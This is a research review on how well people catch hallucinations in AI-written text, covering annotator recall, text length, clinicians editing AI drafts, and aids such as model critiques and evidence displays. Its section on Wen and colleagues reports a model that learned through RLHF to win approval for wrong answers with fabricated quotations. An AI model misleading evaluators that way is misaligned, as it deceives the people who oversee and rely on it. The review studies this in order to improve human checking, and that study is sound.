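If three annotators work independently and each finds 20% of the errors, roughly the recall of Cecil and Freedman's annotators, a majority vote keeps only 10% of the errors, half as many as one person finds alone. Keeping every error that anyone found would raise this to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Voting improves recall only when each annotator finds more than half of the errors. If each finds 80%, the majority finds 90%.

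When Cecil and Freedman compared pairs of first-pass annotators, both annotators reported an error in 313 comparisons and only one did in 2,045. Most of the annotators' flags were correct, so many of the errors that only one person reported must have been real, and a vote could delete them.

Keeping every flag would not work for the hotel blurbs, where more than half of the reviewed flags were wrong. Researchers need to review a sample of the flags raised by only one person before deciding what to do with them.

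Even published labels may contain many mistakes. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, combined six collections of texts in which people had marked hallucinated words. They ran an automatic detector on the texts, and it entirely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked passages. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified 64% of these misses as human labelling errors, which would mean that about 16% of all the human marks were wrong. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, and GPT-5.4 may have missed some real errors for the same reasons the detector did. The collections also differ in whether people marked only the wrong words or a longer passage, so annotators who object to the same date can appear to disagree about how much of the sentence is wrong.

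### Whether to resolve disagreements

The case for resolving disagreements is mainly practical. An editor has to decide whether to correct a sentence, and a test of an automatic checker usually needs one right answer for each item. Han and colleagues had their evaluators discuss disputed claims until they agreed, and HalluTruthQA's annotators sent disputed answers to a subject expert. Such reviews can correct oversights that a vote would preserve. However, the final label doesn't show that someone objected, and the most confident person may win the discussion. Cecil and Freedman instead left sections out of their answer keys when adjudicators disagreed. This avoids forcing a verdict but probably also removes some of the hardest cases.

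Those who want to keep disagreements argue that they are informative. In another part of the hotel study, 30 people judged each of 120 blurbs. After the researchers discarded people who failed an attention check, 19 to 22 judgements per blurb remained. They labelled each blurb with the percentage of these people who saw a hallucination in it, which distinguishes blurbs that divided people from those that nearly everyone rejected. They then tested whether automatic scores rose and fell with that percentage.

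The percentage of people who flag a passage does not show why annotators disagreed. A subtle but real error that one annotator in five notices gets the same 20% as a harmless phrase that one in five dislikes. Before keeping conflicting labels, researchers should give all the annotators the same evidence and let them respond to one another's reasons. If they still disagree about an ambiguous claim, forcing a verdict adds nothing, so researchers can keep both labels with the reasons for them.

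FaithBench comes close to this procedure, because its annotators discussed their differences without having to agree and had labels for disputed cases. These distinctions are easily lost when others reuse the data. Huang and Lane converted FaithBench's three labels into a yes-or-no label to combine it with the other collections. Bao and colleagues also used two categories to score automatic detectors, counting questionable cases as hallucinations and benign ones as acceptable.

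## Whether longer texts hide more errors

People often assume that errors are easier to miss in a long AI text than in a short one. This assumption combines three claims:

- A longer text contains more errors.
- When a text contains more errors, more of them get past the checker, even if the checker is equally likely to catch each one.
- Length itself makes a checker more likely to miss any given error.

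There is good evidence that longer texts contain more errors, so even if readers catch the same share of errors at any length, they will miss more in a longer text. But researchers have barely tested whether length makes each error harder to catch.

### How many errors a longer text contains

If one claim in 50 is wrong, a text with 50 claims will have about one error and a text with 500 will have about ten. The error rate can also rise with length. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the length they requested. Between 100 and 500 words, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions.

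The drop for the biographies means that the share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, an increase of more than 70%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a biography five times as long has about 8.6 times as many unsupported claims (5 × 9.5/5.5).

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the decline. To check whether early mistakes lead to later ones, they falsified the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue. About 91% of the claims in the rest of the biography were supported, whether the opening was true or false. The amount of text the model had already written made no difference either. But precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several, so they concluded that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out. An agent that looks up sources as it writes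 can find new facts, so deep research reports may not show the same decline.

### Where the errors are

If a model runs out of reliable facts as it writes, it should make more errors later in the text. In the biographies with their original openings, 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence were supported, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in all sentences after the first. Most of the decline came right after the opening sentence, which usually contains the best-known facts about a person.

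Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated summaries often became less faithful to the source document near the end (*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*). They had four small models summarize documents of up to about 8,000 tokens, divided each summary into fifths and automatically scored each fifth for faithfulness. For three of the models, the last fifth usually scored lowest. When Llama 3.1 wrote long summaries of 7,000-token documents, its score fell from 0.73 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last. The fourth model, Mistral, showed no such pattern at most document lengths, and its score rose from 0.82 to 0.85 in the same test.

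A score of 0.62 is an average of how strongly the source appears to support each claim, so it doesn't mean that 38% of the claims were wrong. In a separate check, GPT-4 rated the same Llama summaries 83.9% faithful overall. The scoring method compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several pieces could get a low score. Human-written news summaries scored lowest around the middle and recovered by the end, which suggests that the decline is not simply due to how summaries end. However, news summaries often have no concluding sentence, so this comparison doesn't rule out the scoring problem.

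Errors may also cluster near the end of a text because of the kind of content that usually goes there. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had doctors check AI summaries of 100 hospital visits. Most hallucinations were in the sections on the treatment plan and other events, which usually come late in such a document. Of the 48 GPT-4 hallucinations listed in the paper, 27 concerned follow-up appointments, medication or other instructions after discharge. Another 15 filled in details that had been redacted for privacy, which would not happen in normal use. The model may have invented follow-up plans because discharge summaries normally contain them, regardless of where they appear. Omissions were most common in the physical examination, so a doctor who checked only the plan would miss many omissions.

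An error late in a summary need not come from late in the source. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that AI summaries were often least faithful to material from the middle of the source. The length of the source also matters separately from the length of the text being checked. Crowd workers raised more false alarms about hotel blurbs when the source description was longer, but this doesn't show the effect of longer blurbs.

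### How many errors survive the same quality of checking

Suppose a checker has an 80% chance of catching each error, independently of the others. If a text contains n errors, the checker will miss 0.2n on average and has a 0.8ⁿ probability of catching them all.

| Errors in the text | Average number missed | Chance of catching them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 51% |
| 10 | 2 | 11% |
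| 30 | 6 | 0.1% |

To have an 80% chance of catching all ten errors, the checker would need a recall of 97.8%. Few people in the studies so far came close. At a recall of 20%, roughly that of Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators, the checker would miss eight of the ten errors on average.

Catching one error is probably not independent of catching another in the same text. Someone who is tired or in a hurry may miss several errors, while a careful reader may find them all. If half of all checks have a recall of 95% and the other half 65%, the average recall is still 80% and the average number of missed errors is still two, but the chance of catching all ten rises from 11% to 31%. In the extreme case, where each check finds either every error or none, that chance would be 80%. Assuming independence therefore greatly affects the estimated chance of catching every error, but not the average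 number missed.

The same calculation works when nobody knows how many errors a text contains. If 1% of claims are wrong and the checker catches 80% of the errors, each claim has a 0.2% chance of being wrong and going unnoticed. After checking, a report with 25 claims has about a 95% chance of being free of errors (0.998²⁵), and a report with 200 claims has about a 67% chance.

However, eight separate 25-claim reports would together leave an average of 0.4 errors undetected, the same as the 200-claim report. Asking an AI for shorter reports reduces undetected errors only if people end up with fewer claims overall or if the shorter reports have a lower error rate. Splitting the same text into eight files would help only if length itself made people worse at checking.

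### Whether length makes each error harder to catch

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested the effect of length directly, but with very short texts. They asked 24 people to judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems were correct. Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers had made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion and leaving the analysis intact. They sorted all the answers into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements for each group, with 95% confidence intervals.

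| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| AI answer correct | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People did best on medium-length answers, as the researchers had predicted, and slightly better on long answers than on short ones. Being more willing to call answers wrong can't explain the result for medium-length answers, because people also judged correct medium-length answers at least as well as correct answers of other lengths.

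The study provides little evidence about reports, because its answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, so even the "long" ones were shorter than a page. Each problem also had an answer of only one length, and there were only seven wrong answers, an average of fewer than three per length group. The results would look much the same if the medium group happened to contain the easiest errors. The analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between problems, but with so few problems it can't reliably separate difficulty from length. It apparently didn't allow for differences between participants, so the true uncertainty may be even greater than the wide intervals suggest.

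The contradiction study by Glenberg and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because the error stayed the same while the text grew. Overall, students found 79% of the contradictions without the two introductory paragraphs and 51% with them. But the contradiction always came at the end, so adding text also moved it further from the beginning. The longer texts were also only three paragraphs, much shorter than a research report.

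No published experiment appears to have tested how well people find the same errors in longer and shorter versions of a report-sized text. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) did something similar with five AI models, testing them on 36 errors in scientific papers, first with the whole paper and then with only the page that contained the error. Recall rose by 8.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and by about two points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, but it hardly changed for a Qwen model. People read differently from language models, so these results can't be used to estimate human performance, but the method would work with people.

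Length might also affect checking by making people trust a text more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of the explanations accompanying AI answers and asked people to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve their accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when the AI's answer was wrong, people were less accurate if it came with an explanation, and only 17.2% of their own answers were then correct. One participant complained that "one sentence answers felt incomplete". Readers who take length as a sign of care may check a long report less closely, but both experiments were about trust in a single answer, not the search for one error among many claims.

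Research on translation offers some evidence in the other direction. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators marked about as many errors when they saw whole documents (an average of 2.31 per annotation) as when they saw segments separately (2.36). But they also marked about as many (2.37) in documents that the researchers had deliberately made incoherent, and passed these as error-free about as often as the coherent ones. They seem to have judged each segment largely on its own. This may protect people from some effects of length, but it also means that they overlook problems that only appear across segments.

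### Whether checkers tire

If checkers become less attentive as they read, they will miss more errors near the end of a long text, where some models also make more of them. In their pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims in a research report but lost focus as the session went on. They responded in part by building software that let annotators stop and resume. They report the decline only as an observation and give no figures for it.

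Psychologists have studied similar declines since the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that people watching for brief signals detect fewer of them as time passes. They may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may want more evidence before reporting one. Participants in these experiments cannot go back to a signal they missed, but a person checking a report can slow down, reread a sentence or take a break.

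The freedom to choose one's own pace and breaks seems to matter. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes a large study of ordinary screening work in which experts had this freedom. Their overall accuracy rose with time on the task, and they raised fewer false alarms. But they were trained specialists, and they could judge each set of images without remembering the earlier ones.

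Two studies of people judging short texts give conflicting results, and neither is strong evidence. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people whether news items were written by a person or a machine and whether they were legitimate or fake. Accuracy improved over the first 15–20 items and declined after about 30. These results concern the number of separate items judged rather than the length of a document, and the researchers had checked the AI-written items for factual consistency so that the task would not depend on spotting hallucinations. Few people judged enough items to show the decline, since half judged 12 or fewer. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because the paper gives a minimum of five items per person, but 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people average only about two each.

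In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges tried to identify AI-assisted writing, and their accuracy was almost the same in the early, middle and late parts of a session. However, it was close to chance throughout, so it could not have fallen much.

The best evidence that position matters comes from code review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to five files without telling them that two contained planted defects. One defect was in the first file and the other in the last, and the researchers swapped them for about half of the reviewers.

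| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled special case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the special case was statistically significant. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have missed some defects because they spent less time looking. About three quarters of them thought position had not affected whether they found the defects. Since everyone reviewed the same amount of code, the experiment shows an effect of position but can't show whether a longer review would have made it larger.

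*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined reviews of very different sizes, using records of 330,343 code changes. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. The link between the size of a change and later bugs was weaker. The share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth, and it was lowest in changes of around ten files, not in the smallest ones. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so files near the end may also differ in what they do. A later fix doesn't prove that the reviewer missed anything, because a different change may have introduced the bug.

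### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether length makes errors harder to catch, researchers could plant an error in a 500-word passage and give some people the passage alone and others a 10,000-word report that contains it. Both groups would have the same source documents and would mark every error they found. The researchers would compare recall and false alarms within the shared passage only. They would need many passages and several types of error, so that one unusually easy error didn't determine the result. Each error would have to be detectable from the passage and its sources, because people who saw only the passage couldn't notice a contradiction with another page.

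Researchers should place the same passage at the beginning of the report for some readers and in the middle or at the end for others. If people miss more errors even when the passage comes first, they may be skimming because they know the report is long. If they miss more only when it comes later, tiredness or lack of time is a more likely cause. Researchers should also put errors in different passages for different readers. Krishna and colleagues did something similar when they had annotators judge only part of a summary. In early tests, scores were more accurate when each annotator judged a different random sample.

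Errors must also be equally common in both versions. If each version had only one planted error, errors would be much rarer per page in the long report, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In one of the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. Researchers could avoid this by planting errors throughout the long report at the same rate as in the shared passage, and scoring only that passage. Another group could read a long report with planted errors only in the shared passage, to measure how much rarity increases the share of errors missed.

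The time limit would determine what the experiment measures. If everyone gets one hour, readers of the long report have far less time per page, as often happens at work. If time increases with length, the experiment instead measures the effects of tiredness and distraction. Both versions would be useful, and recording how long people spend on the shared passage would help explain any difference in the results.

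To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 60% to 50% at the 5% significance level, the study would need about 385 judgements of planted errors at each length, and more if each person contributed several. Friedman and colleagues had about 56 per length. Supplying the relevant source passages would make the study cheaper, because participants wouldn't have to search long for evidence.

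## Experiments with reviewers of AI drafts and with aids for them

Unlike annotators, whom researchers hire to look for errors, someone who edits an AI draft mainly wants to finish it and looks for errors along the way. Several experiments have measured how many errors remain when people can accept or correct an AI's work. Others have tested whether critiques, explanations or evidence help people catch more errors.

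### Doctors replying to patients

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-written draft reply that the doctors could edit before "sending". Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

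In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. The average doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and all but one doctor sent at least one reply that still contained its error. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty text unchanged. That is at most nine doctors, so at least four others per draft must have edited the text without correcting the error.

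The drafts were short replies to single messages, so people can evidently miss serious errors even in short texts. Two of the errors couldn't be detected from the draft alone. Advice about stomach viruses reads well, and a doctor has to work out from the patient's message what else could be wrong to see that it is dangerous. But every doctor had a draft, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply.

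Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts had a serious error, and if errors are rarer in a real clinic, doctors there have even less reason to stay alert.

Trials in working clinics mostly measured how much clinicians changed AI drafts, which doesn't show whether they removed the errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians used few of the AI drafts on offer and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. A doctor who discards a draft can't pass on its errors, but the doctors in Biro's study edited drafts without removing the errors.

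In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI reported checking, on average, 70% of the content it drafted. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, and those who had seen errors tended to check more. The results don't show whether clinicians skipped passages out of carelessness or because they considered them safe, which would be a sensible use of time if they judged correctly.

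Review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors may be relatively easy to catch, because a misheard word often makes the sentence odd.

### Answers trained to win approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would earn high ratings. If the raters overlook certain errors, this training can reward a model for making them.

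Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (3,700 words) and had two possible answers. A small language model chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not know whether an argument came from the model before or after RLHF.

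The researchers ran the training twice, with different human ratings. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Ratings used in training | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All answers misjudged, before | All answers misjudged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments about such passages | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
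| General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training, but evaluators approved more of them. After the first kind of training, the evaluators judged answers correctly less than half the time.

After training, the model's arguments had lost some of the flaws that used to show they were wrong. Earlier, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. The later arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about free access to research papers with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator accepted the answer, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

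The evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so they were not making less effort. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators after the first kind of training and 76% after the second, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when ten students tested computer programs, with ten minutes for each program. The students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before the model's training and 47.9% after it.

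The time limit is the main reason not to apply these percentages to careful checking. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of a 3,700-word passage in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument. With time to read it all, they would probably have caught more of the fabricated quotations. The source was long, but the AI's text was short. The models were also small and are now old. The effect depended on what the training rewarded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of human approval, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

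### Whether an AI label makes people defer

People might accept a wrong draft because they trust AI, or because they would accept a plausible draft from anyone. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing people the same error and changing only its supposed author. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece, although the errors were in scores rather than prose.

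Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

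When the suggested score was too harsh, the teachers' scores were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 if it came from an AI. The paper describes the error with AI suggestions as 22% larger, an estimate adjusted for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the suggested score was too lenient, the average errors were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that chance could easily explain.

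The label therefore made a modest difference, and only in one direction. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have produced a gap of three points, so teachers corrected only part of the error under either label, even though the list made it easy to see. The wrong suggested score seems to have mattered more than who was said to have given it, though the experiment had no group without a suggested score for comparison.

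Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their scores, and they report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI under both conditions.

People can also come to trust a source because it has been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected by wrong suggestions, with figures of 82.3%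 and 45.5%. The study used images rather than text. It also had no group that saw wrong suggestions from the start, so it can't show how much the first ten correct suggestions contributed to the radiologists' later errors.

### Critiques written by a model

AI can also suggest what might be wrong with a text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and the passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. People had to list as many faults in the summary as they could. Some worked without AI help, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit.

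To create an answer key, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. The writers then judged whether other people's criticisms were valid and whether those criticisms identified the intended flaw.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
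| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques raised recall by two thirds and hardly changed precision, so people reported more false faults as well as more real ones. The figures imply about 0.23 invalid criticisms per summary without help and 0.39 with it, an increase of about 70%. Anyone following up on the criticisms would therefore waste more work, though not a larger share of it.

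People took only slightly longer with the critiques, mainly because they wrote more criticisms. They also found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without them. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content. The critiques also led people to report more inaccuracies, but this increase was smaller.

Even with help, people missed more than half of the intended flaws. The model dated from 2022, and a stronger one would presumably find more of them. But a stronger model doesn't necessarily improve the results of the people working with it. GPT-4's lists of suspected errors also misled the freelancers who checked short-story summaries. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a later OpenAI project, CriticGPT, in which the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the critic alone.

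### Explanations or evidence

An explanation can support a verdict that a claim is true, whereas a critique points out only possible faults. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared such explanations with the evidence they were based on. It used 200 claims that people had written to fool others, half of them true and half false. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after reading ten passages from Wikipedia, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

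On average, people judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But these averages don't show how people did when ChatGPT was wrong.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
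| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

On the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, people who read its wrong explanations did worse than people without help, and people who read passages instead did only a little better. Some of these claims were probably harder for everyone. The published results give accuracy on true and false claims together, so we can't tell how much of each change came from errors found and how much from false alarms.

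The table also allows a rough estimate of when explanations are the better choice. They add 8 percentage points over passages when the AI is right and cost 19 when it is wrong. If p is the share of claims on which the AI is right, explanations win on average when

8p > 19(1 − p),

or when p is above about 70%. ChatGPT was only slightly above this in 2023. Today's models are likely to be well above it on claims of this kind, so explanations would probably give higher average accuracy now, if people respond to them in the same way. But the errors that remain would be the ones people are least likely to catch. If the AI were right 98% of the time, people who responded as in the table would still accept about two thirds of its mistakes.

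Giving people arguments on both sides reduced their reliance on wrong explanations, but it also removed much of the benefit of correct ones. People had to decide which argument was better, and ChatGPT could argue well for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim but repeated that he was third when arguing for it, and some people believed the false ranking.

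People who saw both the explanation and the passages were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. They took slightly longer than the passages-only group, so they had probably read both. With groups of 16 people, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that having the evidence cancels the effect of a wrong verdict.

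When people rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the passages, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Such contradictions may become less helpful for spotting errors as models improve, because Wen and colleagues' model had learned to produce consistent arguments.

Passages may not contain the evidence needed to check a claim. All the necessary evidence was present for 81.5% of the claims, and accuracy was much lower for the others. One person read about the Bee Gees, found "just a couple" of tours and no mention of eleven, and still accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times. The highlighted source sentences in the LongEval study could also lack the necessary evidence.

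### Showing confidence, or using it to divide the work

If people trust wrong verdicts too much, one remedy is to show them the AI's confidence in each verdict. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this and other displays on sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Their AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

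The checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Online workers without help were right on 75.1%, and their majority verdict on each sentence was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right on only 60.5%, while the workers' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

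The researchers then gave workers different parts of the checker's output in ten experiments. Workers relied on the checker too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Seeing only its search results and quotations helped them when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When workers had this evidence for the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the cut-off stayed the same, this implies they judged about 85% of those sentences correctly, up from 71% without help. The 71% came from an earlier round, so practice may account for part of the gain.

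These results fit the estimate from Si and colleagues' data. An AI's verdict helps on average where the AI is usually right, but its verdicts were least reliable on the 280 doubtful sentences. Jain and colleagues found that the kind of help that worked best across all the sentences was not the best kind for the doubtful ones.

As the workers gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping them, and displays that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A company that tested such a tool on new staff could therefore overestimate how much it would help experienced staff.

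Dividing the work by confidence also leaves many sentences that no person checks. Based on the accuracy figures, the checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged without human review, or nearly 8%. It rejected some accurate sentences and confidently passed some that contained errors. This approach can greatly reduce the reading needed for a long report, but the reviewer has no chance to catch the errors that the checker passed.

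### Highlighted words and linked evidence

Software that marks individual words as doubtful seems well suited to long texts because it shows a checker where to look. Huang and Lane point out that a user can then keep the rest of the answer.

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) also links the marked words to the relevant part of the source. In its example, an American disability law applies to employers with "twenty or more employees" according to a summary, but the number in the source is "four to fifteen". The software should mark "twenty" in the summary and "four to fifteen" in the source. It relies on a difference in predictability: a language model can usually predict a faithful word from the passage that supports it, while a hallucinated word is harder to predict.

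This kind of link shows the checker the conflicting passage, not just a related sentence. It works best for contradictions, because an unsupported addition has no such passage to link to.

Both papers measure how well software marks errors, but not whether readers find more errors when they can see the marks. Even if GPT-5.4 was right about the labelling mistakes in Huang and Lane's data, their detector entirely missed about 11% of the real hallucinations. Huang and Lane conclude that subtle unsupported content is difficult even for the most capable model they tested. Subtle errors are also where human readers most need help.

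### What happens to the errors an aid doesn't flag

An aid directs attention to the passages it flags, and a checker may read the others less carefully as a result. Suppose that the aid flags a share f of the errors, the checker accepts a share a of these correct flags, and the checker finds a share u of the errors that the aid did not flag. The checker's recall is then

f × a + (1 − f) × u.

The table gives recall with aids of different quality for a hypothetical checker who finds 50% of the errors alone and accepts 90% of the aid's correct flags.

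| Errors flagged by the aid | Reads the rest as carefully as before (u = 50%) | Reads it less carefully (u = 30%) | Barely reads it (u = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 48% | 34% |
| 60% | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| 90% | 86% | 84% | 82% |

A good aid raises recall even if the checker almost stops reading the unflagged text. An aid that flags only 30% of the errors lowers recall unless the checker still finds at least a third of the others. This calculation assumes that the flagged errors are no easier to find than the others. If the aid mostly flags errors that the checker would have found anyway, it raises recall less, and a smaller drop in the checker's attention to the unflagged text is enough to lower recall.

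None of these experiments measured u directly, but Saunders and colleagues' results hint at it. People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more faults than people who didn't. They adopted about as many critiques from the model as the other group found faults alone, so they must have written only about half as many criticisms of their own. Part of this drop is harmless, because the model had already mentioned some of the faults they would have written down. The rest could come from faults they no longer looked for.

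Readers may also assume that unflagged text has been checked and found correct, although the software may have missed errors in it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people did worse with a wrong verdict than with no verdict. A missing highlight could have the same effect as a wrong verdict of "no error". Similarly, experts who audited a model's verdicts on research reports corrected none of the hidden tests that both they and the model had got wrong.

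To measure this effect, researchers could plant errors, have an aid flag only some of them, and report recall separately for the flagged and unflagged ones. A group without the aid would show how many of the unflagged errors people normally find. Overall accuracy isn't enough because higher recall on flagged errors can hide lower recall on unflagged ones.

Changing the order of work may reduce the problem. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. A checker could likewise read a long report and mark errors before turning on the flags. This keeps the first reading independent of the software, but loses most of the time the software was meant to save.

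## Fabricated references that passed review

Participants in an experiment usually know they are being studied, but published references offer evidence from ordinary work, because anyone can later look up whether a cited work exists. Searches have found invented works in conference papers, medical journals, court filings and a government report, all of which somebody was supposed to check.

### Three kinds of faulty reference

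The crudest fault is a reference to a work that does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, gives examples from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One paper cited an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The journal is real, but the cited volume contains no such article, and the link was fake. Searching for the title exposes this kind of error in about a minute. A software tool called CiteAudit is faster, checking ten references in about two seconds, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

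A reference can also name a real work but get the details wrong. Another NeurIPS paper cited a real article on testing models' reasoning, but left out two of its authors, added a false one, and gave the wrong conference and year. To notice these errors, a checker has to compare each detail with the original publication, which might take a few minutes.

Clicking a reference's link is not enough to confirm that the reference is real. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental health. It supplied DOIs (permanent identifiers for articles) for 33 of the invented works, and 21 of these led to real but unrelated articles.

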